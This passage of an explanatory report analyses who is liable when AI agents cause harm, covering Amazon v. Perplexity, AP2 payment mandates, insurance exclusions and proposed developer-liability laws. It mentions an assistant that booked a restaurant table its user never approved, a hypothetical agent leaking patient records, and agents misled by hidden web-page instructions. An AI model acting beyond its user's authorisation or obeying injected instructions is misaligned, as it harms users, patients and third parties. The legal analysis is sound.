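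The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside on 4 August. The court's decision depended on how the assistant works, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

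Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling remained in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court. The ruling is narrow. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort (the law of civil wrongs). They also left Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users, since a provider that does enough might itself count as the party accessing the site.

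On this reasoning, an American court would probably treat U as the party that accesses H's server if U itself ran the agent. The court might decide differently if the agent ran on the vendor's servers and connected to H from there.

The anti-hacking law would not cover the leak in either case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. H might have a claim under this law if U's agent read record 501. If the agent passed on record 217, H would have to rely on its contract or another law.

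### Mistaken purchases

Payment companies have gone further than most in preparing evidence for disputes about agents. In September 2025, Google and a group of payment and technology companies published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The original design has three kinds:

- An intent mandate records what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price.
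- A cart mandate records the exact items and price. The seller signs it, and so does the user if present.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

Suppose a researcher at U signs an intent mandate to have Dutch medical text labelled for up to €600. The table shows how the mandates might affect four disputes.

| What went wrong | What the mandates show | Who would probably bear the loss |
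|---|---|---|
| The agent spent €900 | It exceeded the signed limit | The agent's provider, or whoever accepted the payment despite the limit |
| The agent chose Spanish labelling, and the researcher signed the cart | The researcher approved the mistake | U |
| The agent chose Spanish labelling without showing anyone the cart | The purchase did not match the instruction | U at first, perhaps with a claim against the agent's provider |
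| The seller delivered something not in the cart | The seller had promised something else | The seller |

AP2 supplies only the evidence, while card-network rules, contracts and consumer law determine who pays. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can take the money back from the seller through a chargeback, which the seller can contest. A cart signed by the buyer would greatly strengthen the seller's case. But the signature does not show that the buyer read the cart, or that the agent chose the items without being misled by hidden instructions on a web page.

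Under US consumer law, who pays depends heavily on whether the customer gave authority. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the limit does not apply if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. For electronic transfers from a bank account, a customer who gives someone else the means of access is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop them. These rules were written for people, and how they apply to software is unsettled. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

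Vogel describes a smaller loss. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find restaurants with free tables. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. A signed mandate that covered only searching would have proved that he had not authorised the booking, but it would not have determined whether the assistant's provider or the restaurant, which had held the table in good faith, should bear the loss.

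### What insurers cover

H, U and the vendor may already have relevant insurance. A cyber policy often pays for notifying patients and defending claims after a data breach, and a professional liability policy may cover a vendor's faulty product. Many such policies were written before agents were common and do not mention AI. A policy that covers only "unauthorised access" might not cover U's leak if the agent used valid credentials, depending on how the policy defines the term.

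Some insurers want to exclude these risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, including some invasions of privacy. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for use in company directors' and professional liability policies.

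Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that pays claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. U would need to check whether the policy covers a single leak by an agent that otherwise performs as well as it did in the assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly the same year, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard. An insurer that requires an audit gives U a financial reason to fix weaknesses before a leak. However, one fault in a popular model could still lead to claims from many customers at once.

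### Operator or developer

In the example, the developer pays nothing even if its model was the main cause of the leak. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposes a model law for American states that would change this. The law would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) as its manufacturer, unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could each be liable to the victim for the full loss, and would then divide it according to how much each contributed to it. Contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses would be void. If a court applied such a rule to the €80,000 and found the developer 30% responsible, the developer's share would be €24,000.

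The main argument for holding the developer liable is that only the developer can correct a fault in the model itself, and U has little power to negotiate the developer's terms. Van Sparrentak compares AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, where nobody would hesitate to blame the manufacturer.

The case for making the operator liable is that U chose the task, gave the agent access to medical records and left it with an email tool. The developer may not have known about any of this. If it had to pay whenever a customer configured an agent badly, it might raise its prices for everyone or refuse to let hospitals and universities use the model. Some legislators have proposed protecting developers on certain conditions. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill that would shield developers who publish how they trained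 and specified their models. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a state bill, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

It is better to decide who pays by the cause of the leak than by a fixed rule for either side. If the same agent leaked records at ten universities with different settings, the likely cause would be the model or the vendor's software. If it leaked only at U, where someone had switched off the filter, U should pay. Patients should not have to wait for the answer, and they don't if every responsible party is liable for the full amount and the parties divide it later. The GDPR already imposes this liability on controllers and processors, but it does not cover a developer that never handles the data.

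Legal scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional tort law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he limits the distinctive problems to complex systems and those that benefit third parties, and calls for targeted refinements. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. Ramakrishnan (2026) objects to relying on lawsuits as the only control on frontier AI. He argues that society depends on developers to discover the risks, so neutral experts or public bodies also need the power to check their work in advance.

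The hospital example gives both sides some support. European patients have a strong claim against U under existing law, and perhaps against H. American patients would have to prove negligence, and in both Europe and the US the developer can often avoid paying.

Several American proposals would increase developers' liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Vogel, Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Their proposal would cover some conduct that *Amazon v. Perplexity* left outside the law, but not careless mistakes.

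The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. The Act is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The patients in the example would be third parties, but the developer could argue that U made the transfer possible by giving the agent both the records and a way to send them.
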